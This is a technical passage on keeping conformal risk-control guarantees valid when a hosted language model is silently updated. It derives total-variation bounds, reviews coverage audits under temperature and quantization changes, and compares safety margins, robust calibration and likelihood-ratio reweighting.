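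If the judge changes during labelling, the guarantee generally covers neither judge's definition of an error. The customer can easily fix this by having one judge relabel all the stored answers, which requires no new responses from the answering model.

Errors in the calibration labels can also affect coverage. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows that in conformal prediction, random label errors tend to spread the scores out, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. In one experiment, calibrating on labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority on about 5% of images, raised coverage of the majority's label from 90% to about 93%. But the paper also proves that for any label noise, some score function gives lower coverage than clean labels would.

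A language model judge looks more like the bad case, because its errors tend to go in one direction. Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 grade answers without seeing a reference, using one call per answer. The judge approved 38% to 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the task, and overstated accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. In the running example, every wrong answer that the judge approves during calibration gets zero loss at all thresholds. This leads to a lower λ̂ than the true errors would allow.

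### How recent papers state the limit

Mouzouni writes that model updates between calibration and use violate exchangeability, which is "a limitation shared by all conformal methods". The recommended remedy is to recalibrate periodically, as after a snapshot is retired. This takes little effort when an answer key or unit tests supply the labels, but the customer still has to know when to recalibrate.

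The paper's "bias immunity" theorem is easy to misread. It extends the coverage guarantee to any agent, however wrong or biased. But the proof fixes the agent's parameters before drawing the calibration data and the next example, so the theorem does not cover a change of model between calibration and the next example.

The second passage lists model-version drift during data collection as something that can correlate repeated samples, but concludes that the coverage guarantee still holds because it depends only on the calibration and test data being exchangeable. This is correct if the drift affects calibration and test questions alike, for instance when a researcher collects all the responses first and then splits the questions at random. It is wrong for a customer whose next question arrives after the drift, because the scores are then not exchangeable even though the data are. Mouzouni's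 stability check re-splits stored responses at random 100 times, which makes the two halves exchangeable by construction. The steady coverage it finds is good evidence that the method works on a fixed model, but the check doesn't test whether coverage survives an update.

Other papers describe the same limit in different settings. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) write, "Agent releases violate exchangeability." They forecast quality scores for 50 AI agents and adjust their error bars as forecasts miss. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, raise the objection for models that keep learning while in use and so may differ at every request. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists model updates, users who adapt to earlier responses, and changing retrieval sources as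 threats to exchangeability. It treats the loss of exchangeability as a reason to adopt online conformal methods, not to abandon conformal ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) includes conformal guarantees without exchangeability in a list of ten open problems, but focuses mainly on how each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, which would be a difficulty even if providers never changed their models.

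The limit also applies to the gate for black-box models that Pang and colleagues describe as "calibrate-once, deploy-often". Theorem 1 supports a single calibration only while the model behind the gate stays the same.

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI agents inside an organization, has the strictest policy. It monitors each agent against a baseline recorded during validation, and treats that baseline as void once the provider releases a new model version. The operator must then suspend the agent immediately, build a new baseline and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation again, with no waivers for the first two tiers of agents. *Recursive Governance* justifies this policy on the grounds that a provider's release happens outside the customer's own change-control process, which would otherwise miss it. But the policy takes effect only if the operator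 learns of the release, so it doesn't protect against updates that the provider never announces.

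## How far the risk can exceed its target

After a silent update, the expected loss can rise above α, but only by as much as the update changed the losses. Total variation distance (TV) measures that change. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If the customer fixed λ̂ before the update, and the next request is independent of the calibration set, then

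E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + B·TV(old, new),

where "old" and "new" are the distributions of the two models' loss functions. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the risk is at most 0.11.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation needs only Theorem 1 for the old model and one fact about total variation.

1. Take any fixed threshold λ. In the running example, R_old(λ) and R_new(λ) are the probabilities of a single event, that the system shows a wrong answer, so they differ by at most TV. For a graded loss between 0 and B, the expected loss is the area under the curve of P(loss > t) as t goes from 0 to B. Each of those probabilities changes by at most TV, so the area changes by at most B·TV.
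2. This holds at every threshold, so it holds at whatever λ̂ the calibration produced. Independence matters here. Because the calibration set carries no information about the next request, the expected loss on that request, given λ̂, is simply R_new(λ̂).
3. Averaging over calibration sets gives E[R_new(λ̂)] ≤ E[R_old(λ̂)] + B·TV. Theorem 1 still applies to the old model, so the first term on the right is at most α.

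The distance is measured between loss functions rather than responses. If an update changes only the wording of responses, the TV distance is near 1 for the text but 0 for the losses.

If an update changes the responses to only a share ε of requests, the total variation distance is at most ε. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault could therefore have added at most 0.8 percentage points to the average risk at first, and at most 16 points in its worst hour. Because the routing was sticky, the increase could have been much larger for some customers.

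TV doesn't measure whether a change was for better or worse. An update that made every wrong answer less confident could have a large TV and still lower the risk. The bound can also be loose for a harmful update. In the earlier example of an overconfident model, 30% of answers are wrong, and all of them move to confidence levels the old model never reached, so TV is 0.30 and the bound is 0.40. The actual risk is 0.30, because the system was already showing a third of those wrong answers before the update.

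A sharper bound replaces B·TV with the largest increase in risk at any single threshold, the maximum of R_new(λ) − R_old(λ). When that maximum is zero or negative, the no-worse condition from the previous section holds. TV is more common in the literature, with the advantage that one number covers every loss computed from the same outputs.

### An update that nearly reaches the bound

Suppose the new model behaves exactly like the old one on 99% of requests, and on the other 1%, chosen at random, it gives a wrong answer with higher confidence than the old model ever reported. TV is then 0.01. The system shows all of these new errors, so the risk is

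0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.109,

against a bound of 0.11. In general, mixing in a share ε of confidently wrong answers raises the risk by ε(1 − α), so the bound overstates the excess by only αε.

The small gap arises because some of the replaced answers were already displayed errors. If the 1% consists entirely of questions that the old model answered correctly, the risk is exactly 0.11. No better bound in terms of TV alone is therefore possible. (Both calculations assume that the old risk was exactly 0.10, as it is on average in the running example when no two scores tie. A system with slack in its threshold has some room to absorb the change.)

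Such an update is plausible. A fault that corrupts one response in a hundred without lowering the reported confidence would have this effect, and a customer tracking average accuracy would see it fall by at most one percentage point.

### Published versions of the bound

The direct bound already appears in work on language models. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrate a threshold for models that screen email for phishing, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate messages. They state that the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε if the distributions of legitimate email in calibration and in use are ε apart in total variation. They also tell users to rescore the calibration emails and recalibrate whenever the model or prompt changes.

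The bound is additive, so it matters much more for strict targets. An excess of 0.01 raises a risk of 0.10 by a tenth but doubles a risk of 0.01. Bista and colleagues saw a change of about this size when they calibrated on legitimate emails from one archive and tested on another. The false-alarm rate of BERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned, rose to 0.021 in one direction. GPT-4o reached 0.017 in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 0.01 both ways. The emails changed here rather than the model, but the same arithmetic applies. Under the bound, a rate of 0.021 implies that the two score distributions were at least 0.011 apart, subject to sampling error on 801 test emails. The texts were much further apart, since a simple classifier could identify an email's source with 97.7% accuracy, so a bound based on the raw emails would have been useless.

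The original paper on conformal risk control contains a far weaker bound. In the published version, Proposition 4 of Angelopoulos and colleagues gives

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + B·[TV(Z₁, Zₙ₊₁) + … + TV(Zₙ, Zₙ₊₁)].

The sum adds a term for every calibration point and is not divided by n. With n = 199 and a distance of 0.01 for each point, it bounds the excess at 1.99, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. The bound gets worse with more calibration data, reaching 10 at n = 1,000. This happens because the proof replaces every calibration point with a draw from the new distribution and adds one TV term for each replacement. The direct argument replaces only the new request, so it needs only one term.

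Proposition 4 also defines each Z as a pair of prompt and true answer. A silent update changes neither, so every term in the sum would be zero and the formula would bound the risk at α. The overconfident model's risk exceeds that bound. To apply the proposition to a hosted model, the customer has to include the model's response, or the loss function itself, in Z.

A third bound lies between these two. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, compare the actual sequence of points with the sequence in which the new point and the i-th calibration point have traded places, and average the resulting distances over i. When the points are independent, each swap puts two of them out of place, so it costs at most 2·TV. The excess is then at most

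2·[TV(Z₁, Zₙ₊₁) + … + TV(Zₙ, Zₙ₊₁)] / (n + 1),

or 2 × 199 × 0.01 / 200 ≈ 0.02 for the same numbers. They prove this for conformal prediction, and it carries over to the running example because its loss is always 0 or 1. Their stronger result measures the distance between prediction errors instead of raw data points, for the same reason that the direct bound uses loss functions.

| Bound | Excess for n = 199, TV = 0.01 | Excess for n = 1,000, TV = 0.01 |
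|---|---|---|
| Proposition 4 of the original paper | 1.99 | 10.00 |
| Averaged bound | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Direct bound | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Barber and colleagues also remark that if the whole sequence is within some distance of an exchangeable one, coverage falls by at most that distance. The direct bound follows from taking the exchangeable sequence to be the calibration set followed by one more request to the old model. This sequence differs from the actual one only in its last entry.

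The averaged bound is more useful when the calibration set mixes models. In the earlier example of a rollout after 120 of the 199 calibration questions, there is no obvious exchangeable sequence close by, but the averaged bound still limits the excess to 2 × 120 × TV / 200, or 1.2·TV. For the overconfident model, the excess is at most 0.36 and the risk at most 0.46. This is loose, since the actual rate was about 0.24. The averaged bound also extends to calibration points with unequal weights, which a later section covers.

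### Measured losses of coverage

Doula and Mühlhäuser, in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how far coverage falls when only the inference settings change. They tested eight open models with up to about 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks where the model picks from a fixed list of answers. The twelve settings combined three levels of numerical precision (16-bit, 8-bit and the 4-bit format nf4) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. Temperature here rescales the model's token probabilities before the method scores each candidate answer, without any random sampling. A low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme.

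The method returned a set of answers, with a target of 0.90 for coverage, the probability that the set contains the right answer. In the main experiment, the deployed model always ran in nf4 at temperature 0.5. The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models for calibration in the same setting, for the average of the eleven other calibration settings, and for the worst of those eleven.

| Benchmark | Same setting | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
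|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, a customer who calibrated in the worst setting would have had a miscoverage rate of 49%, despite a guarantee of at most 10%. The direct bound implies that the loss distributions differed by at least 0.39 in total variation distance, averaged over the models. On MobileActions, the average change was negligible, but six of the eight models still fell below target in the worst setting.

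The averages don't show how much coverage varied between models. On DBPedia-14, average coverage under mismatched settings ranged from 0.795 for one model to 0.946 for another, so the same kind of mismatch made one model's sets too small and another's larger than necessary. Two other ways of scoring the answers were often more conservative but did not remove the problem.

Pooling calibration data from all twelve settings didn't help much. Coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.686. The guarantee covers only the average over a stable mixture, as with random routing between two models, but here every request went to one of the hardest settings in the pool.

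### Temperature and quantization

Two further experiments varied the deployed setting. With the deployed temperature fixed at 0.5 and results averaged over the three precision levels, coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.906 when settings matched, averaged 0.648 when they did not, and was 0.520 at worst. These figures are almost the same as in the main experiment, so the failure was not limited to 4-bit precision. Coverage on CommonsenseQA also changed little, at 0.912, 0.833 and 0.796 respectively.

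With precision fixed at nf4 and results averaged over the four deployed temperatures, the figures for MMLU-Pro were milder, at 0.901, 0.842 and 0.719. But coverage on DBPedia-14 became much worse for some models. For one model, it averaged 0.567 under mismatch and was 0.220 in the worst case.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or quantization alone is enough to cause a mismatch. Their averages are too weak to establish this, because both experiments fixed one feature of the deployed setting but varied the calibration settings over the whole grid. In the main experiment, nine of the eleven mismatched calibrations used a different temperature, and only two differed in quantization alone. The large losses of coverage are therefore probably due more to temperature, and the effect of quantization alone can't be determined from the averages.

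The sizes of the answer sets suggest how a temperature mismatch raises the risk. An answer's score is one minus the probability the model assigns to it. On difficult questions at a low temperature, the model often assigns the right answer a probability near zero, so a matched threshold has to admit most of the options. On MMLU-Pro, the matched sets held an average of 7.1 out of about 9.5 options. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and leads to a stricter threshold. In the worst mismatched setting, the sets held only 2.6 options.

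On an easy task, coverage can instead fall when the temperature rises. The DBPedia-14 model whose coverage fell to 0.220 had sets averaging 0.22 answers, so at least 78% of them were empty. This fits a model that is usually right and very confident at low temperatures. A threshold calibrated at those temperatures admits only high-confidence answers, and the model's confidence is no longer high enough when the temperature rises. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory for predicting whether a given change will raise or lower coverage.

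### How closely the audit resembles a provider's update

Providers do change quantization, and customers can't see the change from outside. The audit's move from 16-bit to 4-bit weights is a severe example. Temperature is a poorer match for a silent update because the customer usually sets it in the request. A jump from 2.0 to 0.5 is more like a mistake in the customer's own configuration, although a provider could cause a similar effect by changing a default or the code that processes the probabilities.

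The audit also leaves out changes to the model's weights, the most important kind of update. New weights can alter both which questions the model gets wrong and its confidence in its answers. A provider's update could therefore do worse than the audit's worst figures, and those figures don't predict the effect of a typical update. They show that the excess can be several times the target even without retraining.

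### Safety margins

The customer can guard against an update by calibrating at α − Bε instead of α. By the direct bound, the risk after the update is then at most α − Bε + B·TV, which is no more than α if TV is at most ε. For ε = 0.03 in the running example, the calibration level drops from 0.10 to 0.07. The rule then requires (number of wrong answers shown + 1) / 200 ≤ 0.07, so the system may show at most 13 wrong answers on the calibration set instead of 19.

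The margin makes the system withhold more answers, even if the provider never changes anything. The table shows how many more for a model that gets 30% of questions wrong. The last two columns give the share of answers withheld when the confidence score ranks every wrong answer below every right one, and when the score is unrelated to correctness. Real scores fall between these two cases.

| Largest TV covered | Calibration level | Wrong answers permitted | Withheld, perfect score | Withheld, useless score |
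|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 19 | 20% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 17 | 21% | 70% |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 13 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 9 | 25% | 83% |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 3 | 28% | 93% |

A margin can't cover a TV of α/B or more, because no positive calibration level would be left. With a 10% target and 199 calibration questions, the limit is slightly lower, at 0.095, and at that limit the system can't show any wrong answers during calibration. No margin on that target could cover a shift like the one on MMLU-Pro, where the TV was at least 0.39.

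With coarse scores, a margin might leave the detection rate unchanged or reduce it sharply. In the phishing experiments of Bista and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 distinct scores. Lowering the target false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.01 left the threshold at the same step, so the system still caught 87.5% of the unwanted emails. At a target of 0.005 it caught 72.9%, and at 0.001 only 4%. A customer should therefore try several margins on the calibration data before choosing one.

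The margin is separate from the allowance for an unlucky calibration set. Suppose a customer wants the risk to stay at or below 0.10 for nine calibration sets out of ten, even after an update with a TV of 0.03. The old model's true risk must then be at most 0.07 for nine sets out of ten. By the Beta law from the first section, this allows only 8 wrong answers among the 199.

The margin protects against any update that raises the risk by no more than Bε at every threshold, whatever its TV. But the customer has to choose ε without knowing what the provider will do next. A margin is a sensible defence against small, frequent changes such as new serving software. It is a poor defence against rare, large updates, because the customer has to use a more conservative threshold every day and the margin still fails when the large update comes. A later section covers how to estimate the size of a change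 from data.

### Robust calibration over a divergence ball

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) developed a more general margin for conformal prediction in *Robust Validation*. The user picks a measure of distance between distributions and a radius ρ, and the method finds a threshold that works for every score distribution within that radius of the calibration distribution. This set of distributions is called a divergence ball.

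They measure the shift between distributions with f-divergences. The likelihood ratio is an observation's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. An f-divergence applies a convex function f to this ratio and averages the result over the old distribution. Choosing f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, and f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

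Cauchois and colleagues reduce the search over every distribution in the ball to a calculation with one unknown. If a threshold has coverage β under the old distribution, let g(β) be its lowest possible coverage under any distribution in the ball. This function depends on f and ρ but not on the data. The user finds the β for which g(β) = 1 − α and calibrates at that stricter level. If the true shift is within the radius, coverage is at least 1 − α, apart from a correction of order 1/n.

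For total variation with radius r, the function is g(β) = max(0, β − r), so robust calibration becomes the plain safety margin. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives this formula for monitoring control systems, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses it for safe planning. Cauchois and colleagues' theory excludes total variation because it requires f(t) to grow faster than t.

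For the χ² divergence, g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)), or zero if that is negative. In the running example, a radius ρ of about 0.0069 gives a calibration level of 0.07, which permits the same 13 errors as a TV margin of 0.03. For a stricter target risk of 0.01, a TV margin of 0.03 is impossible, but a χ² ball of radius 0.0069 still allows calibration at a risk of about 0.0033, given at least 300 or so calibration examples. This is because a χ² ball limits how much more common a rare event can become, whereas a TV ball allows a new kind of error to appear.

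This advantage depends on the divergence being finite, which may not hold after a silent update. Because f grows faster than t, the divergence is infinite whenever the new model produces losses that had zero probability under the old one. The overconfident model, whose wrong answers all have confidence levels the old model never reached, therefore lies outside every χ² or Kullback–Leibler ball of finite radius. This problem is less likely for scores with few possible values, such as a count of agreeing responses, because the old model will usually have produced every value at some point.

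If the shift is larger than the assumed radius but still finite, the guarantee weakens gradually. In the χ² example, a shift of four times the radius doubles the possible loss of coverage from 0.03 to 0.06, so coverage could fall to about 0.87. Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of f and ρ a longstanding problem and propose ways to estimate a plausible radius from the available data. These methods help less with a hosted model, because all the calibration data come from the old model and contain no information about the provider's next one.

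*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes this approach for guarding against the worst joint change in inputs and labels without separating a change in the inputs from a change in how labels depend on them. It proposes a less conservative method that treats the two separately. This distinction suits silent updates well because an update by itself leaves the prompts unchanged and changes only the loss that a given prompt leads to, so none of the margin needs to cover a change in the prompts.

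*When Environments Shift* also describes an alternative based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move slightly and a small share of scores to move anywhere. This would fit an update that adds a tiny amount to every confidence. Such an update can produce a large TV distance when the scores take only certain values, even though a slightly higher threshold would correct for it.

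### Calibrating for several settings at once

A customer who can list the settings that might occur can replace the abstract ball with calibration runs in those settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested two methods of this kind. One of them, MaxThr, calibrates separately in each setting and uses the highest threshold. Since a higher threshold never increases the loss, the guarantee then holds in every listed setting.

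In the main experiment, MaxThr restored coverage to the target or to within about a point of it. It did so by making the prediction sets larger, and the size of the increase depends on the setting in use. On MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.5, the sets grew only from 7.1 options with matched calibration to 7.5, because that setting already needed one of the highest thresholds. Averaged over all four temperatures, they held 8.9 of about 9.5 options, which gives the user almost no information. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, the average set size rose from 2.0 to 3.8.

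Latent-robust tries to avoid this drawback by estimating which setting produced the current response. It uses half of the calibration data to compute a threshold for each setting and the other half to train and calibrate a classifier. The classifier uses the size of the answer set under each threshold to produce a list of plausible settings, and the method applies the highest threshold on that list. It requires no labels at the time of use.

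The guess about the setting can be wrong, so the method divides its permitted error between the two stages. With a 10% target, it allows 5% for missing the true setting and 5% for missing the right answer. This makes the thresholds stricter, which cancelled much of the benefit. On MMLU-Pro, the sets averaged 9.2 options across the four temperatures, more than with MaxThr. The guarantee is also weaker, because it covers the average over settings and not each setting separately.

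A customer of a hosted model can't run the provider's private settings, but could apply MaxThr to several dated snapshots, or to several hosts of the same open-weight model. If grading is automatic, the customer pays only for the requests in each extra run. The highest threshold also covers an unlisted model if that model is no riskier at that threshold than one of the listed models. The threshold may fail for a new model that makes more confident errors than any of them. Latent-robust may also fail because its classifier can only choose among the settings it was trained on, so it may match a new model to an old one with a lower threshold.

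## Reweighting old calibration data by likelihood ratios

A safety margin makes the system more cautious without using any information about the new model. Reweighting keeps the old calibration examples but uses such information to give more weight to those that resemble current traffic and less to the rest.

Statisticians developed the method for covariate shift. The covariate X is the part of an example that the customer can see without a label, and Y is the label. Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes between calibration and use, but the distribution of Y given X stays the same. This happens, for example, when a homework helper gets harder questions before exams but the model remains as reliable on each kind of question.

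### The weighted threshold

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal prediction to this setting. They weight each calibration example by w(x), the likelihood ratio of its covariate x (new distribution over old). Proposition 3 of Angelopoulos and colleagues extends this to any monotone loss between 0 and B. For a new request with covariate x, the threshold λ̂(x) is the smallest λ for which

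[w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)B] / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)] ≤ α.

If every weight is 1, this is the original rule. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant changes nothing, so the customer needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor. Because w(x) appears in the formula, the customer has to recompute the threshold for each request.

The proof follows that of Theorem 1 except at the step that used exchangeability. The chance that the next request is a particular member of the heap is now proportional to that member's weight, instead of equal for all members. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. The next request's expected loss is therefore the weighted average of the losses in the heap.

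Suppose 100 of the 199 calibration questions were hard and 99 were easy, and three quarters of live questions are now hard. The weights are about 1.5 for a hard question and 0.5 for an easy one, so a displayed error on a hard question counts three times as much as one on an easy question. When the next question is hard, the rule permits, for example, 10 hard errors and 7 easy ones, or 12 hard errors and no easy ones, while the unweighted rule would permit any 19 errors.

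Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with five covariates and a target coverage of 90%. They shifted the test data artificially, so they knew the true likelihood ratio. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted points on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

Proposition 3 relies on three premises. The distribution of the label given the covariate must be the same before and after the shift. The customer must know the likelihood ratio. And the old distribution must cover the new one, meaning anything that can occur now could also have occurred during calibration.

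### Choosing the covariate

The natural covariate for a language model is the prompt. A silent update doesn't change the prompts, so every weight is 1 and the formula returns the old threshold. For the overconfident model from earlier sections, the risk stays at 30%. The first premise has failed, because the update changed how likely a wrong answer is for a given prompt. The customer can't detect this from the weights or by comparing old and new prompts.

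The premise becomes much more plausible if the covariate is the prompt together with the response. Whether a given answer to a given question is right doesn't depend on which model wrote it. As long as the judge stays the same, an update changes only how often each response occurs, which is a covariate shift. The prompts have the same distribution before and after, so their probabilities cancel and the weight is

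w(prompt, response) = p_new(response | prompt) / p_old(response | prompt).

The system has already generated the response when it decides whether to show it, so this covariate is available in time.

The loss also depends on the confidence score. If the customer computes the score from the text with a fixed tool, the formula above is enough. If the score comes from the provider's model, the same text can get a different score after an update, so the covariate has to include the score too. If the score measures agreement among several sampled responses, the covariate has to include all of them, and the weight is the product of their likelihood ratios.

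The third premise can also fail. At temperature zero, a model has essentially one response to each prompt. If the new model words its response differently, the old model would never have produced it, so the ratio is infinite. As w(x) grows, the term w(x)B dominates the formula and pushes the threshold to λmax, and the system withholds the answer. The same happens with the overconfident model if the covariate includes the score, because all of its scores are new. In these cases, a customer who knew the true ratio would be safe, but the system would withhold every answer.

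### Why the customer can't compute the ratio

Each weight requires two probabilities, and the customer is usually missing one of them. For a stored calibration response, the old probability is available only if the API returned logprobs and the customer saved them. To get the new probability, the customer needs the new model to score the stored text, but many APIs return logprobs only for tokens the model has just generated, if at all. For a live response, the new logprobs may arrive with the text, but the old probability can only come from the old model, which the provider has replaced. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of its visible answer is an average over all the hidden reasoning that could have led to it, and no API returns that average.

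There are exceptions. If a third party hosts an open-weight model, the customer can run the original weights locally and score any text under the old model. During a planned move between two dated snapshots, both models are available, but running the calibration questions through the new one is simpler than reweighting.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the likelihood ratio instead of estimating it. The method caps how much more probable the new policy can make an action than the old policy did, and it tunes that cap to keep the risk under control. (A policy is any rule for choosing actions, including a language model that chooses responses.) This would suit a provider, which decides what the new model does, but a customer cannot impose such a cap.

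### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A customer who has only samples can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell old responses from new ones. Label the old ones 0 and the new ones 1, and let p̂ be the classifier's probability that a response is new. The estimated weight is then p̂/(1 − p̂), up to a constant. This requires no information on which responses are right, which is its main attraction. The customer can rerun the calibration prompts, or use responses saved from live traffic. (The same classifier can serve as a test for whether the model has changed, which a later section covers.)

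In the wing noise experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues got average coverage of 91.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or random forests. But they had only five covariates, and the true ratio had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes gave a point an estimated probability p̂ of 1 of being new, which made its weight infinite, so they had to restrict p̂ to the range from 0.01 to 0.99.

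The estimate is least reliable where the weights are largest. If the true probability is 0.98, the weight is 49. An estimate of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) makes the general point that where the old distribution has little mass, a classifier's error can be small while the error in the weight has no upper limit, so a more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee good weights. The paper proposes kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the average features of the reweighted old data match those of the new data.

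Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that estimating the likelihood ratio from raw text is statistically and computationally infeasible, so they first use an embedding model to turn each prompt into a vector of 384 numbers. In their setting, the new request's weight can still be far larger than all the others, so they replace it with a constant, by default the largest weight in the calibration set.

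The classifier may also pick up differences unrelated to correctness. Suppose the new model starts every response with a short greeting and the old one never did. The classifier separates the two models' responses perfectly, and the system withholds every answer, even if the new model gets the same questions right with the same confidence. More accurate estimation wouldn't fix this, because the true likelihood ratio is also infinite.

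Simpler features avoid this but make the first premise less plausible. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) trains a light classifier on summary statistics, such as the lengths of the prompt and response and scores from an automatic factuality check. The simplest choice would be the confidence score alone, whose ratio is easy to estimate because the score is a single number. But the premise would then be that answers at a given confidence are right as often as before. If answers with a confidence of 0.9 used to be right 80% of the time and are now right 60% of the time, the weights can't correct for the change.

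### How many examples remain

Even perfect weights have a cost, because a few heavily weighted examples carry less information than many equal ones. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which equals n when all the weights are the same. In the example with hard and easy questions, the 199 examples are worth about 159. Tibshirani and colleagues found that coverage varied more from one calibration set to the next with weights than without. Ordinary conformal prediction varied by the same amount when they cut its calibration set to the effective size.

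For text, the loss is far greater. Suppose an update changes the model only slightly, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit when the logarithms are natural). The probability of each token then typically changes by about 14%. The calculation for a 200-token response follows.

1. The divergences add up over the tokens, so the total is 200 × 0.01 = 2 nats.
2. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of many small terms, one per token, so treat it as normally distributed. The weight itself is then lognormal.
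3. Under the old model, the weights must average 1. For a lognormal weight, this makes the variance of its logarithm twice the divergence, or 4.
4. The average squared weight is then e⁴, or about 54.6.
5. The effective sample size is about 199 / 54.6, or 3.6.

With equal weights, the rule needs at least nine examples for α = 0.10, so 3.6 is too few. The loss grows exponentially with the length of the response.

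| Tokens in the response | Effective size of 199 examples | Examples needed for an effective size of 199 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163 | 243 |
| 50 | 73 | 541 |
| 100 | 27 | 1,470 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 10,865 |
| 500 | less than 1 | about 4.4 million |

Reweighting works much better for short answers, unless the confidence score depends on repeated sampling. Eleven samples of a 10-token answer behave like one 110-token response, which leaves the calibration set with an effective size of about 22.

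The 3.6 figure comes from the long-run average of the squared weights. A customer who put 199 actual weights into the formula would usually get a result several times higher, because a small sample mostly misses the rare, very large weights that dominate the average. The higher result is misleading because those large weights are much more common among live responses.

Proposition 3 fails differently for different requests, because the threshold depends on w(x). The 199 calibration weights add up to 199 on average. When they do, a live response with a weight above about 22 leads to "I don't know" even if the calibration set contains no errors. This happens to about 29% of live responses in this example. For the rest, a handful of calibration questions determine the threshold. The largest of the 199 weights is typically around 30, so a single wrong answer with that weight would push the average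 above 0.10.

Lin and colleagues replace w(x) with a constant, which gives every request the same threshold. They prove that the share of the total weight set aside for the unknown new loss then lies between 1/(m + 1) and 1/(√m + 1), where m is the effective size. For m = 3.6, these bounds are 0.22 and 0.34, both above 0.10, so the system would withhold everything.

The effective size of the whole calibration set can also understate how useful the data are, because a large weight on an answer that the system withholds does little harm. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must answer a minimum share of questions and keep the error rate among shown answers low. In one family of simulations, the number of labelled examples required had a rank correlation of 0.936 with a measure based on the weights of the shown answers, but only 0.026 with the overall effective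 size. The paper also proves that if the customer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both requirements at once, however much data it has.

Reweighting loses examples largely because the likelihood ratios track wording, which can change without affecting the loss. In the 200-token example, the total variation distance between the old and new response distributions is about 0.68, but the distance between the loss distributions might be close to zero.

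### Weighting by outcome instead of wording

Off-policy prediction matches a silent update more closely than covariate shift does. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) consider a system that sees a context, chooses an action and gets an outcome, like a recommender that picks an item for a user. The policy for choosing actions changes, while the distribution of contexts stays the same. For a language model, the prompt is the context, the response is the action, and the outcome is whether the response is right.

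They weight each example by the ratio of the outcome's probabilities given the context, averaged over everything each policy might do. If the old model got a certain question wrong 30% of the time and the new one gets it wrong 45% of the time, a wrong answer to that question has a weight of 0.45/0.30 = 1.5, and a right answer has a weight of 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79. The wording drops out, and with it the explosion in the weights. (To set a threshold, the outcome would have to include the confidence score as well as correctness.)

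To estimate the weights, Taufiq and colleagues draw actions from both policies, use a fitted model to predict how likely each outcome is for each action, and take the ratio of the two policies' average likelihoods. They assume the user knows the new policy, and they estimate the old one from logged data. A customer of a hosted model knows neither policy but can sample from the new one. Several stored responses per calibration prompt could serve as samples from the old one. For a live prompt that wasn't in the calibration set, the customer has no old responses and would have to predict what the old model would have answered.

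The fitted model is the other obstacle. It predicts whether a response to a prompt is right, which makes it an automatic judge, and a customer with a good judge could have it label the new model's responses and calibrate on those directly. Taufiq and colleagues find that their intervals are more accurate than ones built directly from the fitted model, so a mediocre judge might be more useful for weighting than for labeling.

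They also show that if the customer uses estimates ŵ instead of the true weights w, coverage falls by at most half the average of |ŵ − w| over the old distribution. Setting every ŵ to 1 ignores the shift and gives the direct bound from the previous section, because half the average of |1 − w| is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. Estimated weights therefore improve on this bound only if they are closer to the true weights, on average, than 1 is, which is far from certain for long texts.

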